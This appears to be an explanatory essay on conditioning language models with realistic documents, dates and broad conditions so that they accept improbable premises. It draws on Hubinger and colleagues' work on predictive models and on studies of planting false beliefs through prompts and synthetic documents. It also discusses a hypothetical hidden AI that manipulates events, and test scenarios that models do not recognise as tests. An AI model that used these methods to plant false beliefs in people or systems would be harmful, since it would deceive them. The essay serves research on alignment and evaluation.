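# Making improbable conditions believable to a text predictor: realistic documents, metadata and gradual steps

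## How a text predictor interprets an improbable prompt

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers run it over a very large collection of documents, and at every point in each document they adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. A prompt is the opening of a text that the user wants the model to finish.

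Users often want a text from a situation that has never occurred. For example, an economist might want a research review from a world in which an earthquake has halted advanced chip production in Taiwan for two years. The earthquake is the condition, meaning what the economist wants the model to take as true about the world it is predicting. The intended world is the hypothetical one in which the earthquake happened and the documents about it are genuine. Given this condition in its prompt, a model may continue as if from the intended world, or it may continue as if the text were a thriller, a planning exercise or an exam question. Researchers have proposed making the first result more likely by putting the condition into realistic documents, attaching consistent dates and web addresses, or approaching the surprising state through less surprising ones.

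### The prompt as evidence about its source

A text predictor does well only if it can infer what kind of text it is given. The sentence "The patient arrived at 3:40 with chest pain" continues differently in a hospital record and in a novel, but it has no label identifying its source. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story that a language model completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To write a sensible ending, the model needs some representation of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and the author telling the story.

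Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, extend this idea from characters to the whole world. They start from an older thought experiment about a predictor that forecasts the picture from a security camera in a vault. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, the correct forecast is a picture of an undisturbed diamond, so the predictor has to model the camera as well as the vault. They argue that a language model's equivalent of the camera is the entire process that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of that writing reaches the internet, a scraper collects part of it, filters remove some, and software splits the rest into tokens.

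On this view, the predictor's hidden states represent aspects of the world that it never observes directly. It infers the states of the world that would most probably have produced the observations in the prompt, and uses those states to predict the text that follows. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

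A user has limited control over how a model explains an improbable prompt, because the explanation depends on the information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a text reporting that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. From the same text, a model with more information, including that he grew up in the Bay Area, would have to infer a different cause, perhaps an earthquake.

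The model has access to the world only through what it observes, so a user cannot impose a fact on it directly. Hubinger and colleagues use the term observation conditional for a condition that the user imposes only through something the model can observe. The sentence "Taiwan's advanced chip plants have now stood idle for two years" shows only that somebody wrote it. To infer that the plants stand idle in the world it is predicting, the model must weigh that possibility against other explanations for the text, such as fiction or a scenario exercise.

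### A title without a solution

Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) They set the model to choose the most probable token at every step. The continuation began, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem." The rest was an essay about what a solution would involve, which was first defining the system's goals and then developing a framework for its behaviour.

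This is quite a good prediction. Nobody has solved the problem, so a document with that heading, if it turned up today, would most likely be an essay of this kind, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. They report that it was their first attempt and that they did no selecting, but it is still one sample from one model and serves only as an illustration. Naming a well-regarded research group in the heading changed the result to a text that at least claimed to present a solution. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) gives the general rule that conditions sort outcomes by how likely they are, not how good they are. In Jose's example, asking such a model for a great many paperclips produces a story about someone buying a lot of paperclips at a shop.

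### Odds and likelihood ratios

Simple arithmetic describes how evidence shifts the balance between two explanations. Odds compare the probabilities of the two. The likelihood ratio is how much better one explanation predicts a piece of evidence than the other does, and it multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose you receive a letter announcing that you have won a prize. Before you open it, you might put the odds of a genuine prize against a scam at 1 to 100. The letter quotes, word for word, the slogan you sent to a competition last month. Perhaps half of all genuine prize letters would do that, but only one scam in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500, so the odds become 500 to 100, or 5 to 1 in favour of a real prize. If the letter is also on thick, expensive paper, and scammers use such paper as often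 as genuine senders do, the likelihood ratio for the paper is 1 and the odds stay at 5 to 1.

The same calculation applies to the earthquake. For illustration, suppose a predictor gives the earthquake a probability of 1 in 1,000, and half of all reviews of the chip industry would open by mentioning the halt in production if the earthquake had happened. If it had not, 1 in 200 texts that look like such reviews might still open that way, because people write scenario exercises and fiction. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.005, or 100, so the opening raises the odds of the earthquake from about 1:1,000 to about 1:10. An exercise or a story is still about ten times as likely as the earthquake.

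### Base models and assistant models

The model discussed so far is a base model, which developers train only to predict text. Most people instead use assistant models. Developers make these by training a base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they like. Marks and colleagues hold that this further training leaves the predictor largely intact and refines how it represents one character, the Assistant, whose lines it then writes. They are unsure how complete this account is.

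The difference matters in practice for the economist, because a base model treats a news report about the earthquake as the start of a document, while an assistant model treats it as something a user has put into a conversation, where users can put anything. The GPT-3.5 in the title example had already been trained on human feedback, which, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, complicates the interpretation. They also tried the older base model, which mostly repeated itself at the setting they used but also did not seem to treat the heading as the start of a real solution.

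### Where the proposals came from

The proposals began in 2022 as forum posts by AI safety researchers who wanted to obtain research from hypothetical worlds. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) answered a question from Hubinger about how to find out whether a character that a language model simulates is deceptive. He also sketched a way to get a textbook on alignment. His prompt describes a humanity that bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, spends 2 per cent of its GDP on alignment and keeps this up for two thousand years. In the year 4000 its researchers publish a textbook, and others check it for a century. The prompt ends where the textbook begins. Jermyn conceded that this world is improbable and attributed this to our not knowing how to specify probable worlds in any detail.

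Jose's post followed in July. He describes a prompt which states that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast. A strong enough model would take into account how society changes before the impact, and even how early the broadcast must go out if communications are going to fail.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, September 2022) proposes prompting with documents instead of a description. A user who wanted text from a world that had united behind alignment research would write the press statements, news articles and research publications that such a world would contain, and end with the title of a survey paper. Lucassen and Hubinger treat a prompt as a question about how the text would continue if it had been in the training data.

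Lucassen and Hubinger also explained why very unlikely conditions are dangerous for this purpose. If a hidden AI system is arranging events so that the user's condition comes true, the condition holds with a probability of about 1. If its probability in the ordinary course of events is *x*, the likelihood ratio in favour of the hidden AI is 1/*x*, so a one-in-a-thousand condition multiplies the odds of manipulation by a thousand. In a comment on their post, Jermyn noted that this ratio depends heavily on the probability of 1, and that a less capable hidden AI would produce a smaller ratio. The effect still runs in the same direction, because the less likely a condition is by itself, the more it favours any rival explanation that easily produces it.

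Hubinger, Jermyn and three co-authors gathered this work into the 2023 paper. They aimed to get slightly superhuman research out of a predictor by having it predict humans and never other AI systems. About a year later, Hudson, one of the co-authors, wrote in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that the ideas had largely failed to gain traction and that most of the group had moved to other topics, though he still thought the arguments were strong. The techniques now matter at least as much for two other jobs: building tests realistic enough that a model does not recognise them as tests, and editing what models believe.

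### Text and internal state

The main doubt about this approach is that a prompt sets only the model's input, and the model's internal picture of the world may not match it. Two prompts that seem equivalent to the user could leave the model in quite different states. The phrase "simulating a world where the earthquake happened" wrongly suggests that the user has set a variable inside the model's picture of the world.

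Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They do not expect to find a literal Bayesian network inside a language model, or a separate step of backward inference. They use both as ways to think about what a predictor might do. In the fourth part of their work, *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, they also say that their starting point, that language models are well understood as predictive models of the world, had until then been "just an assumption". This is a fair reply to objections to the mechanism, but it leaves open whether models behave as if they were weighing explanations, which can be tested.

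*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a prompt can make a model accept a false claim. For each of 24 false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F (350°F is usual), the researchers had a strong model write 20 prompts, as convincing as possible, and kept the best. An assistant model given that prompt used the claim in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, unless the claim was egregiously false. It often gave the claim up when it was told to reason from common sense and first principles, or when a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

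This result probably doesn't count against the Bayesian picture by itself, because a predictor that followed the odds would weigh one prompt against many recipes and would also name the baking temperature when asked what was wrong. The experiment does show that a model can make full use of a premise without giving it much credence. Measurements of the model's internal activity support the same conclusion, but less firmly. A simple classifier trained to separate true from false statements mostly classified the prompted claims as true. A stricter one, trained on a smaller model specifically to find planted falsehoods, could pick out most of them, though Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference need not amount to disbelief.

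### Do models infer like this?

Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that an ideal predictor can learn from its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference, under specified assumptions about its training data. People sometimes read more into this result than it shows. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

The best direct evidence comes from artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six openly available models long strings of the letters F, Q and V. Each string came from a small random process that moves between hidden states and emits a letter at every step. Predicting the next letter as well as possible requires keeping a running probability for each hidden state. The researchers could read those probabilities off the models' internal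 activity with a linear formula, which accounted for 83 to 99 per cent of the variation at the best layers. Overwriting the probabilities with unrelated values made the predictions much worse, so the models were using them. The models were inferring hidden states from observations, much as Hubinger and colleagues describe. But their predictions took roughly 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, and the researchers had picked processes that the models could learn to predict well.

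The match is looser with more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one model write ordinary English while he nudged it, token by token, towards one of eight hidden settings, and then trained a small model on the result. He could identify the current setting from the small model's internal activity 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the full procedure.

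The results differ when researchers ask models for probabilities directly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on twenty questions and on classifying fictional proteins, and compared their stated beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires. The models generally broke the rule. Recent models that reason at length before answering did far better, and when they could run code they came close even where no exact formula exists. This is only partly reassuring for the economist, because the models had to state a probability in those tasks, whereas a model that simply continues a review of the chip industry has no reason to calculate one. The paper also cites earlier findings that models, unlike a strict Bayesian, weigh evidence by its position in the prompt. This suggests that the order of the documents could matter as well as their content.

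A model can recognise which source is more reliable without giving that much weight in its answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three versions of the Qwen model identified the source with the better track record 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but swapping the track records changed their final choices by only 0 to 4 percentage points. Other systems that recognised the better source about as well gave it much more weight.

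## Choosing the condition and counting its rival explanations

The economist first decides exactly what the model should take as true. Her draft condition is the earthquake and the two-year halt in chip production. She can impose it only through text, so she also has to consider who else would write text stating it. The numbers in her example are illustrative.

Other users might want much the same condition for a different reason. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, because a world short of chips is less likely to contain a powerful AI whose writing the model might predict in place of a human's. A catastrophic solar flare or a slump in AI research would also work. The model must not assign these events too low a probability.

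### Who else would write it

Suppose the prompt is one sentence: "Taiwan's advanced chip plants have now stood idle for two years." If it comes from a thriller, the next paragraph probably introduces a character. If it comes from a scenario exercise at an insurance company, the text goes on to a question about which claims the participants would pay first. The thriller and the exercise are rival explanations, meaning they account for the text without the intended world, and they lead to continuations the economist can't use.

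Parody is another rival explanation, since a serious prompt can closely resemble a joke. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post on a forum for AI safety researchers just as well as a real attempt to get a textbook out of a model. Inconsistencies also suggest fiction. In another of their examples, a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics leads the model to treat it as an animated film. A review that reports a two-year halt but unchanged phone prices would be inconsistent in the same way.

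The model may also infer that the text is a prompt. Its training data very probably contains prompts that people wrote for other language models, and an improbable opening fits that explanation well. The model might then continue with whatever the user would have added to a longer prompt, such as further instructions. But recognising a prompt is harmless as long as the model still predicts what would follow if the text were genuine. Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to solve this problem anyway, since a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

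In deliberate imitation, a human or an AI writes a text meant to look genuine. A speculator betting against chip companies might forge a news report about the halt. The economist's own documents will also be imitations, which limits what she can achieve with them.

The last rival explanation is that a hidden AI has arranged events, or the reports of them, so that the condition appears to hold, because it expects people to read the model's prediction and wants to control what they read. The documents would look entirely genuine in that case, so this explanation needs a separate calculation.

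### The event and the texts about it

The continuation depends on what share of the texts asserting the earthquake are genuine, which is different from how likely the earthquake is. Any particular lottery draw of six numbers from 49 has a chance of about 1 in 14 million, yet the newspaper that prints it is almost always right, because hardly anyone invents lottery results. Conversely, another influenza pandemic before 2050 is quite likely, but nearly every text that describes one today is fiction or a planning exercise.

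For the earthquake, suppose the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that people would write 100,000 texts stating the two-year halt if it happened. That makes 100 genuine texts on average. Suppose also that novelists, satirists, planners and prompt-writers produce 99,900 texts stating the halt whether or not it happens, and that deliberate imitators produce 100. The starting odds are then

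genuine : ordinary rivals : deliberate imitation = 1 : 999 : 1

and the genuine share is about 0.1 per cent. This is worse than the earlier odds of 1 to 10, which applied only to texts that already looked like industry reviews and left imitation out.

The genuine share can change a great deal even when the event's probability doesn't. If novelists and planners had written a hundredth as much about chip disasters, the ordinary rivals would start at about 10 instead of 999, and the genuine share would be about 8 per cent. An economist choosing between two equally probable disasters should therefore prefer the one people make up less often.

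### Why imitation sets a ceiling

Suppose the economist adds evidence that appears 2,000 times as often in genuine texts as in ordinary rivals. An imitator copies that evidence, so the same factor applies to imitations. The odds of genuine text to ordinary rival to imitation become 2,000 : 999 : 2,000, which makes the genuine share 2,000 out of 4,999, or 40 per cent. The table gives the shares for other factors.

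| Factor against ordinary rivals | Genuine | Ordinary rivals | Deliberate imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 48.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% |

For any factor *L*, the genuine share is *L* / (2*L* + 999). As *L* grows, the share approaches 50 per cent but never exceeds it, because even evidence that rules out every novel and exercise leaves one imitation for each genuine text.

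The following sections split the factor of 2,000 into 50 from realistic documents, 10 from dates and addresses, and 4 from intermediate steps. Multiplying these assumes that each adds something new. If a newspaper's style already makes the model expect a newspaper's web address, the address contributes a factor of less than 10.

Only evidence that imitators cannot copy would raise the ceiling. Hubinger and colleagues mention testimonials that researchers have signed cryptographically, which a forger could not produce. The economist could not produce them either, since nobody in the real world has signed a statement about her earthquake. More generally, some things are much easier to check than to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. She can leave such things out and let the model assume whatever is most plausible, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that the omission may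 itself reveal that the prompt is fabricated, if the missing items are exactly the ones that are hard to fake.

The ceiling depends on how common imitations are to begin with. The genuine share could approach 91 per cent if genuine texts outnumbered imitations ten to one, but it could never pass about 9 per cent if imitations outnumbered genuine texts by the same ratio. How common imitations are also changes over time. Hubinger and colleagues compare an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990, which the best human players almost certainly played, with one in 2022, which almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems write more of the text on the internet, it will become more likely that an AI wrote the same polished review of the chip industry.

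How much imitation matters depends on the user's purpose. If the model is only imitating a research review, the continuation would still read like one, but its content would be what someone in the present world thinks such a review would say. That may be good enough for an economist who wants a plausible list of consequences, but it defeats the purpose for a researcher who wants to see how a model behaves when it takes its situation to be real.

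### The hidden AI and the floor on probability

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* argues that improbable conditions make a hidden AI more likely, which also limits what a user can safely ask for. A condition with a natural probability of *x* multiplies the odds of a manipulated world by 1/*x*.

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that a manipulator exists. A condition with *x* = 1/100 raises the odds to 1 to 100. The economist's earthquake, with *x* = 1/1,000, raises them to 1 to 10. A condition with *x* = 1/100,000 raises them to 10 to 1, so the model should mostly predict text from the manipulated world.

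The odds are even when *x* equals the prior odds, here 1 in 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that below this floor, the user should expect the output to come from the manipulator. Adding conditions about the future doesn't get around the floor, because a manipulator that already exists can make those conditions hold too. The floor could also be quite high by the time anyone has a sufficiently powerful predictor. They note that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have built might be enough to raise it.

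Lucassen and Hubinger derive a slightly different floor for a user who has another plan available. Let *m* be the prior odds of manipulation and *s* the odds that the other plan succeeds. After the condition, the odds that the world is natural are *x*/*m*. Even if a natural world guarantees success, conditioning beats the other plan only when *x*/*m* is greater than *s*, so *x* must be greater than *m* × *s*. With *m* at 1/10,000, the floor is 1 in 2,500 if the other plan has 4 to 1 odds of success, and 1 in 40,000 if it has 1 to 4 odds. They advise staying far above this floor, since anyone close to it would need extraordinary confidence in their forecasts.

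A cautious user sets a stricter limit. To keep the odds of manipulation at 1 to 100, for example, the condition needs a natural probability of at least 1 in 100. Repeated sampling adds to the risk. If each run has an independent chance *p* of coming from a manipulated world, a user should expect to meet one after about 1/*p* runs. The runs are not independent if the model assigns a manipulator's existence a probability of 0 or 1 and the user doesn't know which, because the runs are then all safe or all unsafe.

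For the economist, this rival explanation matters little. Odds of 1 to 10 add 0.1 to the starting count for every genuine text. Documents from a manipulated world carry the same evidence as natural ones, so the final odds are 2,000 : 999 : 2,000 : 200, and the genuine share falls from 40 to about 38 per cent. The argument matters much more to someone who plans to build an AI system from the research that the model predicts, because one manipulated answer could be disastrous.

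### Can the manipulator foresee the condition?

The ratio 1/*x* holds only if the manipulator foresees every condition. In his comment on the post, Jermyn also proposed preventing that foresight by choosing the condition at random. If a manipulator guesses the user's condition with probability *p*, the ratio is *p*/*x*, which can be less than 1. A user could write down ten strategies that would work equally well and draw one at random, so that *p* is at most 0.1. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push politics in a useful direction.

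Lucassen replied with an example in which four helpful events exclude one another, each has a natural probability of 1/8, and the user conditions on one drawn at random. A manipulator guesses the drawn event a quarter of the time, so the ratio is 1/4 divided by 1/8, or 2. The ratio is also 2 if the user conditions on "one of these four events happens", because that has a natural probability of 1/2 and a manipulator can guarantee it. If each event had a probability of 1/4, the ratio for a random draw would be 1 and the model would not shift towards manipulation. But the four events would then cover every possibility, so one of them would have happened without any condition.

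The same holds for chips. Suppose ten different disasters could each halt production, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If we draw one at random, the chance of drawing it (0.1) divided by the chance of it happening (0.001) gives a ratio of 100. Conditioning on "one of the ten", which has a probability of about 1 in 100, gives the same ratio. Jermyn accepted the point and concluded that users should impose the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen agreed, but wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomisation, because it might still help in a more complicated case.

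The exchange also implies that some details don't raise the odds of manipulation. If the economist picks a reporter's surname at random from a thousand, that surname would appear in that place about one time in a thousand in a natural world, and equally often in a manipulated one, because the manipulator cannot foresee the draw. The details that raise the odds are the ones she needs, because a manipulator could predict them.

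The calculation may also overstate the danger because *x* covers every natural way the documents could have come about, including ways the user never thought of. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility for a condition about unusually good alignment research. The model might infer that the whole field is further along, which makes the research much less surprising. From a report that Taiwan's plants have stood idle for two years after an earthquake, the model might infer a moderate earthquake followed by a long dispute over rebuilding, instead of one that destroyed every plant. This would limit how improbable the condition can be, and so how strange the model's explanation gets. The economist would have less reason to worry about manipulation, but the model's world would no longer be quite the one she had planned.

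### The broadest condition that suffices

The resulting rule is to choose the broadest condition that is still sufficient. Lucassen and Hubinger explain that thinking through specific mechanisms helps a user estimate how likely an outcome is, but writing those mechanisms into the condition makes it less probable than necessary.

The economist can test each part of her draft by asking what she would lose without it. If she allows any cause for the halt, its probability might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, and the odds of manipulation would fall from 1:10 to 1:50. If a halt of one year were enough, the probability might be 1 in 50 and the odds 1:200. But a broad condition leaves the model to fill in the cause, and the most likely cause of a long halt might be a blockade. A review written after a blockade would be largely about war and sanctions, which wouldn't help her study recovery from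 a natural disaster. She therefore keeps the earthquake and the two years. She drops the magnitude, the epicentre and the list of damaged plants because her question doesn't depend on them.

Lucassen and Hubinger also observe that only text comes out of the hypothetical world. The economist needs somebody to have written a good review, but she doesn't need the industry to have recovered or governments to have followed the review's advice, and asking for these would only make the condition less likely. She should also date the review soon after the halt, because a longer simulated period leaves more time for a dangerous AI to appear.

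Even when the condition is broad, the documents that express it should be specific. Genuine reports are full of names and dates, and a vague one would look more like an exercise.

### How improbable the model finds it

These calculations all use the model's own probability for the condition, which may differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that understands international politics so well that it assigns an extremely low probability to a major nuclear war. A user who treats war as a fairly safe condition would then be far below the floor without knowing it. The user can get the model's estimate for a future event, but getting one for a changed version of the present is much harder.

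It is risky to take the estimate from the probability a model gives a sentence, because that probability also reflects the choice of words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models do not reliably distinguish sentences about possible but improbable events from sentences about impossible ones. Models did worse when the word that made the event impossible was more closely related to the context, more typical or more frequent. An economist who compared "earthquake" with a rarer word for a disaster would partly be measuring how common the two words are.

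A multiple-choice question seems to work better than asking the model for a rating. Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims into four grades of plausibility, from events after the model's training cutoff (the date after which it has seen no text) to egregious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Before implanting the claims by training the model on synthetic documents, they measured how plausible it found each one. Its ratings from 1 to 10 predicted the success of the training only weakly. The probability it gave to the false version, when asked to choose between that and the true one, predicted success well and accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures (*r*² near 0.6). The experiment tested training, so it doesn't show how well the same probability would predict the success of a prompt.

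The closest test of prompts, Sutradhar and Roger's *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), used the same four grades. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a tag stating its fact, so that the model would learn to treat any new fact in the tag as something it already knew. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. Even for egregious claims, the model did nearly as well as models trained on that one fact when answering questions about the fact's consequences and making rough numerical estimates that depended on it. But when a user pushed back over several turns, egregious claims were among those that held up worst.

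Facts dated after the training cutoff did worse than with individual training on every measure, which is surprising because the model has no memory of events that contradict them. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no other information about these events, so it attributes them to the text it was given. Such a fact may be plausible to the model and still have only one possible source.

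The date of a claim is also a poor guide to its plausibility. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, claims dated after the cutoff were the easy ones, partly because many of them denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The larger collection by Sutradhar and Roger includes a claim that physicists announced the discovery of a "chrono force" in March 2026, which general knowledge of physics makes very unlikely whatever the date. The economist's earthquake falls between these. It would come after the cutoff and contradict nothing in the model's training data, but it would be a major event for which her prompt is the only source.

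## Writing the documents that carry the condition

The economist has settled on an earthquake and a two-year halt in chip production. She now writes texts that people would have written if these events had happened, puts them in the prompt, and adds the opening of the review that she wants the model to continue. Lucassen and Hubinger proposed this method in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. A single sentence about the halt would take less work, but a company's full notice to its shareholders is better evidence that the halt happened. Thriller writers and exercise planners often write one-sentence mentions of such disasters but seldom write out a whole notice.

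Documents also influence assistant models more than plain assertions do. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports an experiment that attributed the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party, or an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work. The credible source changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did.

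### Four documents for the earthquake

The economist starts with a page of notes, kept out of the prompt, on when the earthquake struck, which sites stopped, when they restarted and what happened to prices. Researchers who generate training documents begin the same way. Slocum and colleagues first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true, because changing one fact affects others. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the writer would have to decide whether the year was still the same length.

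She then chooses the genres. The most useful are those that a real earthquake would almost certainly produce and that novelists and planners rarely imitate. Seismologists publish a bulletin within minutes, a listed company has to inform its investors, and trade journalists follow prices for as long as the shortage lasts. An eyewitness account of the shaking would be a poor choice, since fiction is full of them. From her notes she writes three short texts and the opening of a fourth, with invented details throughout:

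> Earthquake report. Origin time 03:12. Epicentre 24.6° N, 120.9° E. Depth 11 km. Magnitude 7.3. Maximum intensity 7, Hsinchu and Miaoli.

> Notice to shareholders. Production at our Hsinchu and Taichung sites has stopped. All night-shift staff are accounted for. We are assessing the damage and cannot yet give a date for resuming production. The dividend announced in March is unaffected.

> Contract prices for advanced chips fell for a second month as Taiwan's plants shipped their first wafers since the earthquake. Several buyers who changed suppliers during the two-year halt do not plan to return.

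> Substitution and Recovery after the Taiwan Production Halt: A Review. Abstract.

Each writer knows only what such a person would know at the time. The seismologist has no reason to mention chips, and the company cannot know two days after the earthquake that the halt will last two years. Only the trade journalist mentions the halt's length, in passing. Sutradhar and Roger similarly vary their training documents. Some state the fact outright, while others assume it as background, mention it in passing or add supporting detail.

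The bulletin includes the magnitude and epicentre, which the economist had dropped from her condition, because every genuine bulletin does. She can draw them at random from the values that could cause such damage, so that a hidden AI could not predict them.

Like Lucassen and Hubinger, she ends with little more than the title of the paper she wants, because any sentence of the review she writes herself is one the model doesn't predict. But a title alone could also belong to a blog post or a student essay. Adding the word "Abstract" makes a journal article more likely without specifying any of its content.

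The four texts also need a reason to appear together. On the internet, a bulletin, a shareholder notice and a trade report rarely share a page, so someone who finds them together might reasonably suspect a prompt. She could present them as items in a news archive, or as source documents reprinted at the front of the review.

### The "ARC Technical Report" trials

In one early trial, naming a source in a document's title changed how GPT-3.5 continued it. Hubinger and colleagues gave a late-2022 version of the model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote an essay explaining that there is no single solution. They then changed the heading to "ARC Technical Report: A full solution to the AI alignment problem", after the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that works on the problem. This time the model wrote an introduction announcing that the report "presents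 a full solution".

The change is consistent with the idea that the model infers a source. Anyone can write a general essay under the first heading, but a research group that publishes a technical report under the second has presumably tried to solve something. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to have a solution, and that they could not tell whether it was the best attempt the model could make. The text they print announces a set of principles and strategies but contains none.

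The trial used one sample for each heading, and Hubinger and colleagues report no comparable success with davinci, the base model. It is therefore weak evidence about base models, for which the proposal was designed. It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

### What changes the judgement of current models

Researchers have since measured how genre, source and style affect the weight models give a claim in their prompt. In most of these experiments, the model chooses between conflicting claims or judges whether an article is true. Both tasks differ from continuing a document, and the claims are usually less surprising than a two-year halt in chip production.

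The type of source consistently affects which information a model favours. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and attributed the tables to invented sources. The models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. They favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations. These results support the economist's choice of an official bulletin and a trade journal over an eyewitness account.

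The publisher may matter more than the author. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested seven models that read images of web pages. The outlet's name and web domain could outweigh how well sourced the article was, while the author, signs of authority and page format mostly had no significant effect.

Claims about a source's reliability work on some models but not others. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source described as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often models followed the wrong answer.

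| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The economist can't make much use of this even with Gemma, because companies don't state their own accuracy in shareholder notices. Such a line would make the document look like part of an experiment.

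An article's subject can affect whether a model believes it, even when its style has little effect. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models genuine articles and asked whether they were real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly called entertainment news fake more often than hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Lai then had the entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news with their main claims intact, which changed the judgements little and inconsistently. The economist may therefore gain less from a sober tone than from choosing a genre that people use for facts of this kind.

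References and a confident tone may not make a document more convincing either. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested models on real web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. It found that references and a confident tone had a neutral to negative effect, and that a page's relevance to the question mattered much more than its style. The models in that study are now old. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the wording of Chinese news headlines changed how severe and how misleading models from four families judged the news to be. Supplying the body of the article substantially reduced the effect on severity, so an economist who prompts with headlines alone relies on their wording more than necessary.

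Sutradhar and Roger note a result that complicates the advice to imitate sober official genres. The models in their experiments acted on false facts more when the facts were in a narrative style. Even if a story form suggests fiction, a model can go along with a story without taking it to be true. A narrative may therefore suit an economist who only wants the model to use the premise, but it is riskier for a researcher who needs the model to believe it.

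### How many documents, from how many sources

Adding documents helps only if they bring new evidence. If ten newspapers reprint the same agency report, a careful reader learns little from the tenth that wasn't in the first. Models don't always make this distinction. When Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models the same social media user's table twice, all of them favoured it over a conflicting table from a government agency. When the heading of a single table listed two users, so that nothing was repeated, the models still favoured the government's table. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their preference for the government's table.

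Newer models seem to respond more to where a report comes from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 percentage points, and having a second person pass on the same report moved them by 5.7. Giving the second person a separate observation moved them by 58.7 points. The same change moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. The two experiments used different models and different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. For a current model, the economist should focus on a few sources that would each have learned of the halt independently.

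The seismologists meet this standard with their instruments, the company with its damaged plants, and the chip buyers with their unfilled orders. An agency summary of the company's notice would add little.

The order of the documents can matter too. In the same study, reordering the reports in the prompt shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2. Chronological order is the natural default for an archive, and she can check whether another order changes the result.

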